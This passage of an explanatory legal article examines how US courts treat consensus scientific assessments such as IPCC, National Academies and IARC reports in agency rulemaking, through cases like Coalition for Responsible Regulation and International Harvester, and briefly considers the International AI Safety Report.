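# Consensus scientific assessments in rulemaking records: from the IPCC to the International AI Safety Report

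## What are a rulemaking record and a consensus scientific assessment?

Before a US federal agency can issue many health, safety and environmental rules, it has to settle a scientific question, such as whether a gas warms the climate or at what dose a solvent causes cancer. Agencies often answer by citing a consensus assessment, a report in which an expert panel reviews existing research and states what it jointly supports, though the panel need not be unanimous. Agency staff can instead review the primary studies, the original research that such panels read, themselves. Many of the assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). In the best-known use of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 2009, based largely on assessments,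 that greenhouse gases may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The D.C. Circuit considered this endangerment finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), and the EPA rescinded it in February 2026.

Administrative law governs whether a court will accept a consensus scientific assessment as the basis for a rule, and this question now arises for artificial intelligence too. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for governments, reviewing the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. No federal safety rule exists for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), so no court has decided whether the Report could support one. The decided cases come from other fields, and their outcomes depend on what an agency must submit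 to a court and how the panel it cites reached its conclusions.

### From proposal to final rule

Agencies issue most rules through the procedure in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies act. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021), the notice must identify the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or its subject. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and respond to the "significant" ones, and it may change the proposal based on them. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of basis and purpose. The APA requires a "concise general statement", but for a contested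 scientific rule the statement can run to hundreds of pages.

The rulemaking record is the set of studies, comments and explanations before the agency when it issues a rule. A court judges the rule on that record. At the proposal stage, the agency puts in its notice, its draft analysis of costs and benefits, and the science it relies on. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to national rules, has held since 1973 that an agency may not keep critical data from commenters, so an assessment that matters to the rule belongs in the record from the start. Commenters add their own studies and sometimes attack the panel that wrote the assessment. The agency adds its replies with the final rule. EPA attached the procedures of the IPCC (2016) and a description of the study process of the National Academies (2016) to one such set of replies, which let any reviewing judge read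 each body's account of its own methods.

### What a court asks

A party harmed by the rule can ask a court to set it aside. The judges decide from the record, without holding a trial or hearing new experts. Under a principle from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot make up for a weak explanation by writing a better one in their brief.

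Courts usually apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, checking whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice rationally. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed the ways an agency can fail: relying on factors Congress did not intend, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reaching a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Lawyers also call this "hard look" review, and the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2025 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2025) lists *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) under that heading. In that case, the Supreme Court halted an EPA plan on smog-forming pollution that crosses state lines because the agency had probably failed to properly answer a concern raised in the comments. The concern was unrelated to the atmospheric science; it was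 whether the agency's cost reasoning still held if some states dropped out.

Some statutes use another standard, substantial evidence, which means enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the agency's finding, considering the whole record. The APA applies this standard to findings in formal, trial-like proceedings, but Congress also wrote it into the Occupational Safety and Health Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act for ordinary rules. The two tests differ little in practice, and the D.C. Circuit held in 1984, in an opinion by then-Judge Antonin Scalia, that they require the same factual support. Under either test, a judge may have to uphold a rule even if they would have read the evidence differently.

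Courts treat questions of law differently. For forty years, under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), they accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. The majority did not change the rest of judicial review. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that section 706 of the APA "does mandate that judicial review of agency policymaking and factfinding be deferential". Where Congress has given an agency discretion, through a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", the court determines the limits of that discretion and checks for reasoned decisionmaking within them. CAELP's guide for practitioners, *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), makes the same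 distinction.

A court reviewing a scientific rule therefore faces two separate questions. Judges decide what "endanger" or "unreasonable risk" means in a statute, and no panel of scientists can settle that. The agency initially decides whether the evidence meets that standard, and an assessment can carry weight in that decision.

The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the review of a proposed Utah railway under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), extended deference on technical matters, at least in environmental review. The law firm Fredrikson notes that the Court told judges to be at their "most deferential" toward an agency's predictive and scientific judgments. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) finds the same idea in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, a 1983 nuclear power case, but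 argues that the 2025 majority went beyond precedent by granting substantial deference to nearly every choice an agency makes under NEPA, including scope and level of detail. NEPA requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not limit what they may then approve, so it is only an inference, though a fair one, that judges would defer as much to the science behind a rule that imposes duties on companies.

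### How the IPCC reaches a conclusion

The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, and the scientists who write its reports assess published research instead of doing new research. It has three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and reducing emissions. Under procedures last amended in 2013 (IPCC, 2013), governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers nominate experts. The officers of the relevant working group then choose authors, aiming for a range of scientific views, a spread of countries, gender balance and a mixture of people with and without IPCC experience.

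IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature and must justify any unpublished source. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks and ordinarily for no less than six. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. Once the report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the review comments and the authors' responses on its website. If a commenter in a rulemaking alleges that the panel ignored some line of research, agency staff can check whether a reviewer raised it and how the authors responded.

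Governments take part again at the end, when they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line in a session with the scientists. The underlying chapters receive only "acceptance". A fact sheet from the IPCC (2024) explains that this signifies a comprehensive, objective and balanced treatment, without line-by-line discussion. The cover of a full report must carry the words "not approved in detail". After acceptance, chapter authors may make substantive changes only to keep the chapters consistent with the summary.

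The summary is thus partly a negotiated text, and critics of a rule can object to relying on it for that reason. *Politics of approval*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes governments receiving the final draft a day or even an hour before the session opens, and treats the session as their last opportunity to "contain, control or elevate" its meaning. A systematic study of the revisions by Mach, Freeman and colleagues found that government review and approval generally lengthened the summaries, by 17% or more. The added length alone doesn't show whether the findings became weaker or stronger. An agency can avoid the objection by citing the chapters instead of the summary.

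IPCC authors must also use calibrated language, meaning fixed words for degrees of likelihood or confidence. A separate guidance note contains the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

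The bands nest, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". When authors cannot defend a number, they state their confidence in words, from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the Stanford researcher Bommasani (2025) presents the process as a model for NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. He stresses that IPCC authors proceed by reasoned agreement instead of voting, and that the fixed terms let them report uncertainty where they disagree without forcing a consensus.

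### How the National Academies reach a conclusion

The National Academies are private, non-profit institutions. Congress chartered the oldest, the National Academy of Sciences, in 1863. Federal agencies commission many of the Academies' studies. The sponsor and the Academies first agree on a Statement of Task, which sets the questions for the study. The Academies then provisionally appoint a committee of volunteers. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, the public can object to a proposed member before the Academies decide whether the committee has the right expertise and a fair balance of viewpoints. The committee gathers information, deliberates and drafts a report, which outside experts review. Checks for conflicts of interest continue while the committee works.

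Federal law backs up a good deal of this. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) sets rules on openness and balance for panels that advise US agencies. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2022) takes in almost any group that an agency establishes or utilizes to get advice, but it excludes a committee that the National Academy of Sciences creates. Congress attached conditions to that special position in 1997, which now stand in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. When an Academy committee has worked under an agreement with an agency, no agency may use its advice if federal officials managed or controlled the committee. The Academy must also have:

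- published the members' names and short biographies and taken public comment on them;
- made its best efforts to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, and promptly disclosed any conflict it judged unavoidable;
- balanced the membership fairly and kept the final report its own independent judgment;
- opened data-gathering meetings to the public and summarised the closed ones, with exceptions for protected information;
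- released the report and named its principal outside reviewers.

An agency that cites a commissioned Academy report can therefore point to a process that Congress specified. The statute has no comparable provision for the IPCC or IARC.

The National Academies review their reports strictly but privately. They ask reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report answers its task, "not whether they concur with the findings". The committee doesn't know who the reviewers are, and one or two outside arbiters decide whether it has dealt with their points. The reviewers' names are released when the report is published, but the drafts and comments never are, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. A litigant can therefore find out who reviewed an Academy report but not what they objected to, whereas the IPCC posts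 its drafts and review comments on its website.

### How IARC reaches a conclusion

IARC is the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization. Each of its *Monographs* evaluates whether an agent, such as a chemical, a virus or an occupation like painting, can cause cancer in people. Under the preamble that governs the series (IARC, 2019), a Working Group of scientists is responsible for the whole evaluation. IARC selects them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. An expert with a conflict may attend as an Invited Specialist, but cannot draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Health officials and observers may watch and, at set times, speak. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their declared interests so that outsiders can report undeclared ones.

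The group meets for about eight days. Subgroups on exposure, human studies, animal studies and biological mechanisms settle their drafts, and then the full group debates and adopts them. In general it reviews only studies that journals have published or accepted, though it can consider other final, public material if there is enough detail to judge the quality. It aims for consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement and "not necessarily unanimity". IARC does not release the working drafts. The outcome is a place in one of four groups:

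| Group | Meaning | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans; or sufficient evidence in animals together with strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues |
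| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of the same three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Most other cases, often because research is missing |

"Mechanistic evidence" here means evidence that the agent has the biological properties of known carcinogens. A Group 3 listing is no certificate of safety.

All four groups concern hazard, which is the capacity to cause harm under some conditions, rather than risk, which is the chance and size of harm under actual conditions. IARC identifies a cancer hazard even where the risk at ordinary exposures looks low, and in 2019 it removed the word "risks" from the series title to make this clear. The groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the potency of the agent, so tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 even though they are not equally dangerous. The Working Group does not extrapolate to doses below those in the data, and it makes no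 recommendations on regulation. If a statute requires an agency to find a risk of some size, the agency has to get the exposure levels and the relation between dose and response elsewhere.

### What agencies gain and lose by citing syntheses

Cost is the most obvious reason for an agency to use these reports. Some 6,000 experts a year volunteer for the National Academies alone, and no regulator could hire their equivalent for one rule. Panels also cover more ground than an agency's own staff can. An IARC evaluation combines epidemiology, animal experiments and cell biology, and an IPCC report covers subjects from atmospheric physics to economics. Citing a panel also adds credibility, because an agency that picks its own studies can be accused of picking convenient ones. The agency can point to the panel's conflict checks, its outside review, and authors the agency did not choose (or, with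 the Academies, could not control). This helps when the agency is judged on whether it considered the evidence.

An agency that relies on a consensus assessment gives up some direct scrutiny of the data. Panels mostly read published papers and seldom see the raw measurements behind them, and the agency is even less likely to see them. A panel can therefore miss a flaw that a journal's referees also missed, and the agency can then repeat it in the preamble of a rule. IARC and IPCC panels reduce this risk by judging the quality of the studies they use. But the agency must still answer significant comments, and staff who know a study only from a panel's summary will struggle when a commenter attacks the study's methods in detail.

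Assessments also go out of date. The IPCC has produced six full assessments since 1988. IARC stops accepting data about a month before a Working Group meets and publishes the volume about nine months after the meeting. The National Academies do not revise a finished report even when the science has changed, although they may start a new study. The agency then needs time to propose a rule, take comments and answer them, so the science in the record may be several years old when a judge reads it. The agency can add newer primary studies to the record, but its staff then have to assess those studies themselves.

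## Why did a court let EPA rely on the IPCC?

EPA based its endangerment finding on consensus assessments by the IPCC and two American bodies. States and companies sued, arguing among other things that the agency had let those bodies decide the science for it. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation*, three judges of the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in June 2012 and upheld the finding. They reasoned that EPA had used the assessments as evidence and made the decision itself.

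The finding followed from *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Section 202(a)(1) of the act requires EPA to set standards for a pollutant from new vehicles if it judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare. The challengers wanted EPA to also consider the benefits of activities that emit greenhouse gases, the effectiveness of emission limits and society's ability to adapt. The judges held that EPA had to decide only whether the gases may endanger health or welfare and whether vehicles contribute, and that both questions call for scientific judgment.

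The rest of the ruling depends heavily on that step. The assessments described how the climate was changing, what was causing the change and what harm it might do. With cost and policy excluded, they covered most of what EPA had to decide.

### The delegation claim

Besides the IPCC's work, EPA used reports from the US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP), which coordinates climate research across 13 federal departments and agencies, and from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. *Procedural Review of EPA's Greenhouse Gases Endangerment Finding Data Quality Processes* (2011), by EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, lists the main sources as the IPCC's 2007 assessment, 16 USGCRP reports and four Research Council reports. EPA summarised these sources in a technical support document that it published with the finding.

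EPA took part in some of this work itself. It is a member of the USGCRP and was the lead agency for two of the 16 reports, according to a Supreme Court brief by a critic of the finding, the Institute for Trade, Standards and Sustainable Development (2013). EPA staff also joined the US delegation that approved one of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers.

The challengers argued that EPA had improperly "delegated" its judgment to these bodies. They cited *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), in which the same court had stopped the Federal Communications Commission from handing certain decisions to state regulators. Lawyers call it subdelegation when an agency hands an outside body a decision that the statute gives to the agency. The D.C. Circuit called the argument "little more than a semantic trick". It said that EPA had looked for existing evidence and decided whether it justified a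 finding, as anyone making a science-based judgment must do, and did not need to "re-prove the existence of the atom every time it approaches a scientific ...". The court did not object that much of the evidence consisted of syntheses, because individual research papers also summarise earlier work and build on it.

They did not stop at that general point. According to the opinion, the record indicated that EPA had:

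- evaluated the processes that the bodies used to develop their assessments;
- reviewed the contents of the assessments;
- considered the depth of the scientific consensus behind them;
- read them together with the public comments on the science before deciding whether the evidence warranted a finding.

According to its Office of Inspector General, EPA answered the significant comments in 11 volumes. EPA also looked at individual studies that the assessments had not covered. It gave these studies limited weight, but checked whether any of them should make it trust the assessments less, and concluded that none did. Without that check, EPA would have had little to say to a commenter who presented a new study.

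The court did not say how much of this an agency has to do. It found EPA's record sufficient, but a thinner one might or might not pass. The court also did not fault EPA for never submitting the finding to its Science Advisory Board, a standing panel of outside experts. The judges doubted that the law required EPA to do so, since it had shown the draft only to the White House office that reviews regulations. Even if the law did require it, they said, the challengers had not shown a substantial likelihood that the board's review would have significantly changed the outcome.

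### How "very likely" became EPA's central finding

EPA concluded that the rise in human greenhouse gas emissions was "very likely" the root cause of recent climate change. The IPCC had used the same phrase in 2007. The D.C. Circuit called EPA's conclusion the "linchpin" of its decision and examined the evidence EPA gave for it, which came in three parts. The judges did not convert "very likely" into a percentage or discuss whether the IPCC's 90% threshold was high enough.

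One line of evidence was basic physics. Over the previous half-century, natural forces such as the sun and volcanoes would probably have cooled the planet, yet it warmed. The lowest layer of the atmosphere also warmed while the layer just above it cooled. Greenhouse gases would produce that pattern, whereas a brighter sun would tend to warm both layers.

EPA also used estimates of past temperatures. Studies showed with high confidence that average surface temperatures in recent decades were higher than at any time in the previous four centuries. They also suggested, with significant uncertainty, that many individual places had been warmer in the last 25 years than in any similar period since the year 900. The judges mentioned this uncertainty and still counted the studies in EPA's favour.

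The remaining evidence came from computer models of the climate, which reproduced the recent warming only when scientists included human emissions.

"Very likely" covered only the link between emissions and warming, so EPA also needed evidence that warming could cause harm and that motor vehicles contributed to warming. It found that more extreme weather, higher temperatures, changes in air quality and more pathogens in food and water were likely to harm health. It also found risks to agriculture, water supplies, coasts, energy and wildlife. The court found substantial evidence for each of these links.

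Industry groups argued that this evidence, much of which they did not dispute, left too much uncertainty to support a finding. The judges answered that the words "may reasonably be anticipated" require a forward-looking judgment, and they relied on *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the circuit's precedent for acting under uncertainty. If EPA had to wait for certainty, it could not do the job Congress had given it, which was to prevent harm. The Supreme Court had already said in 2007 that EPA could decline to decide only if the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment. The challengers had shown only some residual uncertainty, which was therefore not enough to block the finding.

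Texas, leading the states, made the related objection that EPA's finding was a "subjective conviction" because the agency had not defined the concentration of greenhouse gases, or the amount of climate change, at which danger begins. The court replied that the statute does not require a number. Danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a smaller one can qualify. For example, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 200 deaths both have an expected toll of 100. A fixed cutoff for probability or severity alone could miss one of two equal dangers. The court did not require EPA to calculate expected harm, though it noted that many of the agency's individual findings were quantitative.

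The court based its answer to Texas on the wording of section 202(a)(1), so that reasoning would not help an agency whose statute requires it to find a specific level of risk.

### Ten petitions and two errors

In November 2009, shortly before EPA issued the finding, emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia appeared online. The unit had contributed to one of the main global temperature records and to the IPCC's assessment. EPA then received ten petitions to reconsider the finding. The petitioners argued that the emails cast doubt on the conduct of IPCC scientists, that the IPCC's report contained errors taken from sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and that newer studies contradicted the finding. EPA denied all ten petitions in August 2010 and published a 360-page response.

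Under the Clean Air Act, EPA has to reopen a rule for a late objection only if the objection is of "central relevance" to the outcome. EPA takes this to mean that the objection must substantially support revising the rule. The D.C. Circuit found that only two of the alleged mistakes seemed to be errors, and EPA had relied on neither. The IPCC had said that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when the right figure was 26%. It had also exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers were retreating, claiming that they could vanish by 2035.

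The states said the IPCC's use of unreviewed sources was itself a reason to reopen the finding. The judges pointed out that the assessment drew on around 18,000 peer-reviewed studies and that the IPCC's procedures openly allowed some unreviewed material. They also dismissed a new study of storms because it concerned past trends, while EPA had relied on projections. Finally, they rejected the states' argument that EPA's 360-page response amounted to a revised finding, which would have needed its own round of public comment.

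The judges therefore asked whether an error had affected a conclusion that EPA used, not whether the IPCC ever made mistakes. An agency would find it easier to show that an error didn't matter if it had said exactly which findings it relied on than if it had adopted the whole assessment.

### The case against the ruling

Two weeks after the decision, the law firm Wiley Rein argued in its *Administrative Law Bulletin* (2012) that the court had departed from earlier law. It objected partly on grounds of accountability, because courts had long stopped agencies from giving their powers to outsiders, which leaves the public unable to tell who is responsible. The IPCC, the USGCRP and the Research Council had no duty to notify the companies that a greenhouse gas rule would affect, or to consider their views. The firm thought EPA had deferred to these bodies instead of deciding independently.

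The firm made a large concession when it said that the ruling broke with the earlier cases in "spirit and substance, if not the letter". In the telecommunications case, state regulators' decisions would have bound companies. No IPCC conclusion bound anyone in the United States until EPA adopted it, and companies could challenge the IPCC's work in their comments to EPA. Some could also have commented earlier, because the US government used a *Federal Register* notice to collect expert comments on drafts of two of the IPCC's 2007 volumes, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General.

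The firm's other complaint, about deference, is harder to answer. Judges give an agency "an extreme degree of deference" when it evaluates scientific data because the agency has technical expertise. The *Administrative Law Bulletin* argued that if EPA took its conclusions from other bodies, it had not used the expertise that justified the deference. The court applied the usual formula without discussing this problem. One possible defence is that EPA also needed expertise to judge whether the assessments were sound and to answer 11 volumes' worth of objections. But on that reasoning, an agency with nobody able to follow a panel's reasoning would have a much weaker claim to deference than EPA had. The opinion doesn't say so, but its account of EPA's own work would have been unnecessary if citing the IPCC were enough.

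Critics also doubted that EPA had three separate sources. The Institute for Trade, Standards and Sustainable Development pointed out that every USGCRP and Research Council report summarised in EPA's support document cited at least two IPCC reports. Those citations are a fair reason not to treat the three bodies' findings as independent confirmation of one another. They don't show that any of the findings was wrong, since a panel that reads an earlier assessment can still disagree with it.

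The institute filed its brief to persuade the Supreme Court to take the case. In October 2013 the justices agreed to hear only a question about permits for factories and power plants, so they never reviewed the ruling on assessments. EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026, but that did not overturn the ruling either, because an agency cannot withdraw a court's precedent.

### The dispute over federal peer-review rules

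Another line of attack was based on the Information Quality Act, also called the Data Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000. The act directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to issue guidelines on the quality of the information that agencies publish. OMB added rules on peer review in 2005. Agencies have wide discretion over how to review "influential scientific information", and they can rely on an earlier peer review if it was adequate. The rules are much stricter for a "highly influential scientific assessment", a synthesis that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year or that is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. The agency must normally arrange an outside review of such an assessment and publish both the results and its response. Its own scientists generally can't serve as reviewers.

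Senator James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee, asked the EPA Office of Inspector General in April 2010 to check whether EPA had followed such rules. EPA had asked 12 federal climate scientists, one of whom worked for EPA, to review its technical support document at three stages. The agency did not publish the panel's comments or its own replies, and for the two later versions it kept no record of how it had dealt with the comments. EPA also never stated which category the document belonged to. The Inspector General concluded that it was a highly influential scientific assessment, because EPA had weighed the strength of the science by choosing which studies and conclusions to include. The Inspector General found the review acceptable for influential scientific information but not for a highly influential assessment.

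EPA disagreed, saying that the document only summarised findings that others had already peer-reviewed, and that the Administrator had relied mainly on the assessments themselves. OMB first told the Inspector General, in general terms, that a document summarising the "state of the science" would count as a scientific assessment. After discussing the matter with EPA, OMB wrote that EPA had reasonably placed this particular document outside the stricter category, but the Inspector General did not change his mind.

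OMB's reading deserves weight because it wrote the rules, but EPA's position was a little awkward. The agency had to show that it had weighed the evidence to defeat the delegation claim, but it also had to say that its main scientific document didn't include that weighing to avoid the stricter peer review. Both statements can be true only if EPA weighed the evidence elsewhere, in the finding itself and in its replies to comments.

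A second criticism bears more directly on the court's reasoning. EPA had explained in the finding why it accepted the other organisations' work, but the EPA Office of Inspector General could find no supporting documents showing what analysis EPA had done before publishing that work. Nine months later, the judges gave EPA credit for evaluating how the assessments were made. They relied on EPA's published explanation, while the Inspector General had looked for the working papers behind it. An agency's published explanation can therefore satisfy a court even when critics have a legitimate complaint about missing working papers.

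Advocates on both sides said the Inspector General's report supported them. *Inspector General Finds EPA Climate Science Fails Tests*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank that had opposed the endangerment finding, accused the agency of "relying on junk science". The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) press release *EPA followed the law on greenhouse gas endangerment finding* (2011) stressed that EPA had met the statutory requirements for rulemaking. EDF was right about the statutes, though the Inspector General had found gaps in the peer review. The report did not support CEI's charge, because the Inspector General had tested neither the science nor the IPCC's procedures.

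The Institute for Trade, Standards and Sustainable Development went further in its brief, arguing that the IPCC and USGCRP assessments were themselves highly influential, so EPA should have made sure that their peer review met the federal standard. Its evidence of poor review came from the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies that examined the IPCC's procedures in 2010 at the request of the UN and the IPCC. The council found that IPCC authors often ignored the rules for flagging unpublished sources, and that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors. It also reported that sources that were not peer-reviewed made up 16% of the literature cited in the physical science volume of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, 41% in the volume on impacts and 64% in the volume on reducing emissions.

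Those percentages weaken the finding less than they first seem to. They describe the 2001 assessment, but EPA relied mostly on the 2007 one, for which the brief could only estimate that the figures were similar. The lowest figure was for physical science, the subject of EPA's "very likely" conclusion. The figure for impacts is more troubling, because EPA also had to show harm to health and welfare. EPA replied, in a passage the brief quotes, that some IPCC procedures could be improved but that independent investigations had found no reason to doubt the underlying work. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011.

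None of this affected the outcome in court, where the D.C. Circuit reviewed the science and the ten petitions without mentioning the Information Quality Act. Another appeals court had already held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the act gives private parties no legally enforceable right to correct information. A challenger can still argue that bad peer review made a regulation arbitrary, but a breach of OMB's rules is not enough by itself to overturn the regulation. The choice of panel matters in practice because OMB's rules generally presume that the official findings of the National Academy of Sciences have had adequate peer review, but make no such presumption for the IPCC.

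### How far the ruling reaches

Courts have also accepted IPCC projections under the Endangered Species Act. The Act requires agencies to decide whether a species is threatened solely on the "best scientific and commercial data available", so they cannot consider costs, much as under section 202(a)(1).

The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened in 2008 because the bears depend on sea ice and the ice was shrinking. The agency used IPCC climate models to project the loss of ice over the next 45 years. Sea ice projections do not show how many bears will survive, so it took the biology from other sources, including new studies by the US Geological Survey. The D.C. Circuit upheld the listing in 2013. The statute covers species "likely" to become endangered, and the challengers had argued that the agency therefore needed to show a probability of 67–90%, the IPCC's range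 for "likely" at the time. The court rejected this because the agency had not adopted the IPCC's definition when it applied the statute, so an agency can use a panel's projections without being bound by the panel's definitions.

The bearded seal case concerned a longer period. The National Marine Fisheries Service listed a Pacific population of the seal in 2012, using IPCC-based projections of sea ice up to 2100. A district court in Alaska struck down the listing, partly because it found projections that far ahead too speculative. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Alaska Oil & Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016). It accepted that the projections became more variable after 2050 but held that they were still useful evidence and that the agency had been open about their limits.

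Both cases show that the D.C. Circuit's approach works outside the Clean Air Act and for forecasts as well as causes. They are less helpful for a statute that requires an agency to weigh costs or prove a particular level of risk, because a climate projection would resolve much less of the legal question.

The most recent test is *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided fourteen years after *Coalition for Responsible Regulation*. In 2024 EPA had lowered the annual limit for fine soot particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Its scientific basis was an Integrated Science Assessment, which is EPA's synthesis of the research, together with a 2022 supplement on newer studies. Industry groups and states challenged the limit. After a change of president, EPA itself asked the court to strike it down, but the judges unanimously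 refused. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* notes that striking it down would have spared the administration from repealing the limit through rulemaking.

The challengers and EPA argued that the agency should have thoroughly reviewed the science again instead of just adding a supplement. The D.C. Circuit held that the Clean Air Act requires a thorough review every five years but not for a revision in between. Reviewing more studies that were unlikely to affect the limit "could delay but not improve the result". The ruling is useful to any agency whose main synthesis is becoming outdated, although the court was interpreting only the Clean Air Act.

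EPA's outside advisers agreed that 12 was too high but disagreed on what should replace it. Most recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred one between 10 and 11. EPA chose 9, explaining that it was slightly below 9.3, the lowest average exposure reported in key US studies of health effects. The court accepted this explanation and said other choices could also have been reasonable. It again promised "an extreme degree of deference" to an agency's evaluation of scientific data, two years after *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes.

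The 2026 decision confirms that agencies still get this deference, but it does not settle the objection that Wiley Rein raised in 2012. EPA's own staff had written the soot synthesis, under a statute that requires EPA to publish the scientific criteria for each limit. So the court did not need to consider an assessment by an outside body, and it did not cite *Coalition for Responsible Regulation*.

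## How have courts treated National Academies reports?

In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation*, EPA agreed with the panels it cited. In three other cases, EPA decided against an Academies report or used the doubts in one as a reason not to act. It lost all three, at least in part, but for different reasons. In the Yucca Mountain case, Congress had required EPA's rule to follow the Academy's findings. In a dispute over car exhaust, Congress had made the Academy's study one of several conditions for a decision. In the climate case, the statutory section EPA was applying did not mention the Academies. These differences largely determined how far EPA could depart from a report and what it had to explain.

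### Car exhaust and the missing technology

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by at least 90%, starting with the 1975 models. It was not sure that they could do it. It therefore allowed EPA to postpone the standards by one year, and it told the National Academy of Sciences to study whether compliance was feasible. EPA could grant the delay only if:

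- the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the industry had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the company asking for the delay had shown that effective technology was not available;
- the Academy's study and other information had not indicated that it was available.

The Academy's committee reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers might still succeed, but only if drivers replaced the catalyst that cleans the exhaust, low-lead fuel was widely available, and regulators averaged emissions across vehicles. International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler all asked for the delay. EPA refused in May 1972.

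Little of the test data supported EPA's prediction that manufacturers could meet the standards. Of the 500 test cars that manufacturers and their suppliers had run, only one had met the standards, and none had covered the 50,000 miles that the law treated as a car's useful life. EPA based its prediction on the companies' measurements, which it adjusted using its own assumptions about fuel, wear and catalyst replacement.

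The D.C. Circuit heard the companies' challenge that December and the next day ordered EPA to explain how it had considered the Academy's report and why it disagreed, if it did. EPA answered that its decision was generally consistent with the report and that its regulations already covered catalyst replacement and low-lead fuel. It declined to make a judgment about averaging.

This did not satisfy the court. Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, compared EPA's method with the Academy's and found large differences that EPA had not explained. The most striking one concerned the "deterioration factor" in EPA's formula:

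emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The Academy had used a factor of 2.5, so emissions would rise as a car aged. EPA's average factors for Ford were 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which meant a Ford's exhaust would get cleaner with age. Suppose a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. At 50,000 miles it would emit 0.24 grams per mile by EPA's factor, which is within the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams by the Academy's, which exceeds it.

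EPA had also departed from the Academy's method for General Motors. It took emissions readings from cars with no catalyst and calculated how much a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would reduce them. The Academy had put the margin of error in the manufacturers' data at 20–30% either way, but EPA gave no margin for its prediction. EPA based its forecast for the three big companies on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car, whereas the Academy had used 55 vehicles to recommend an interim standard.

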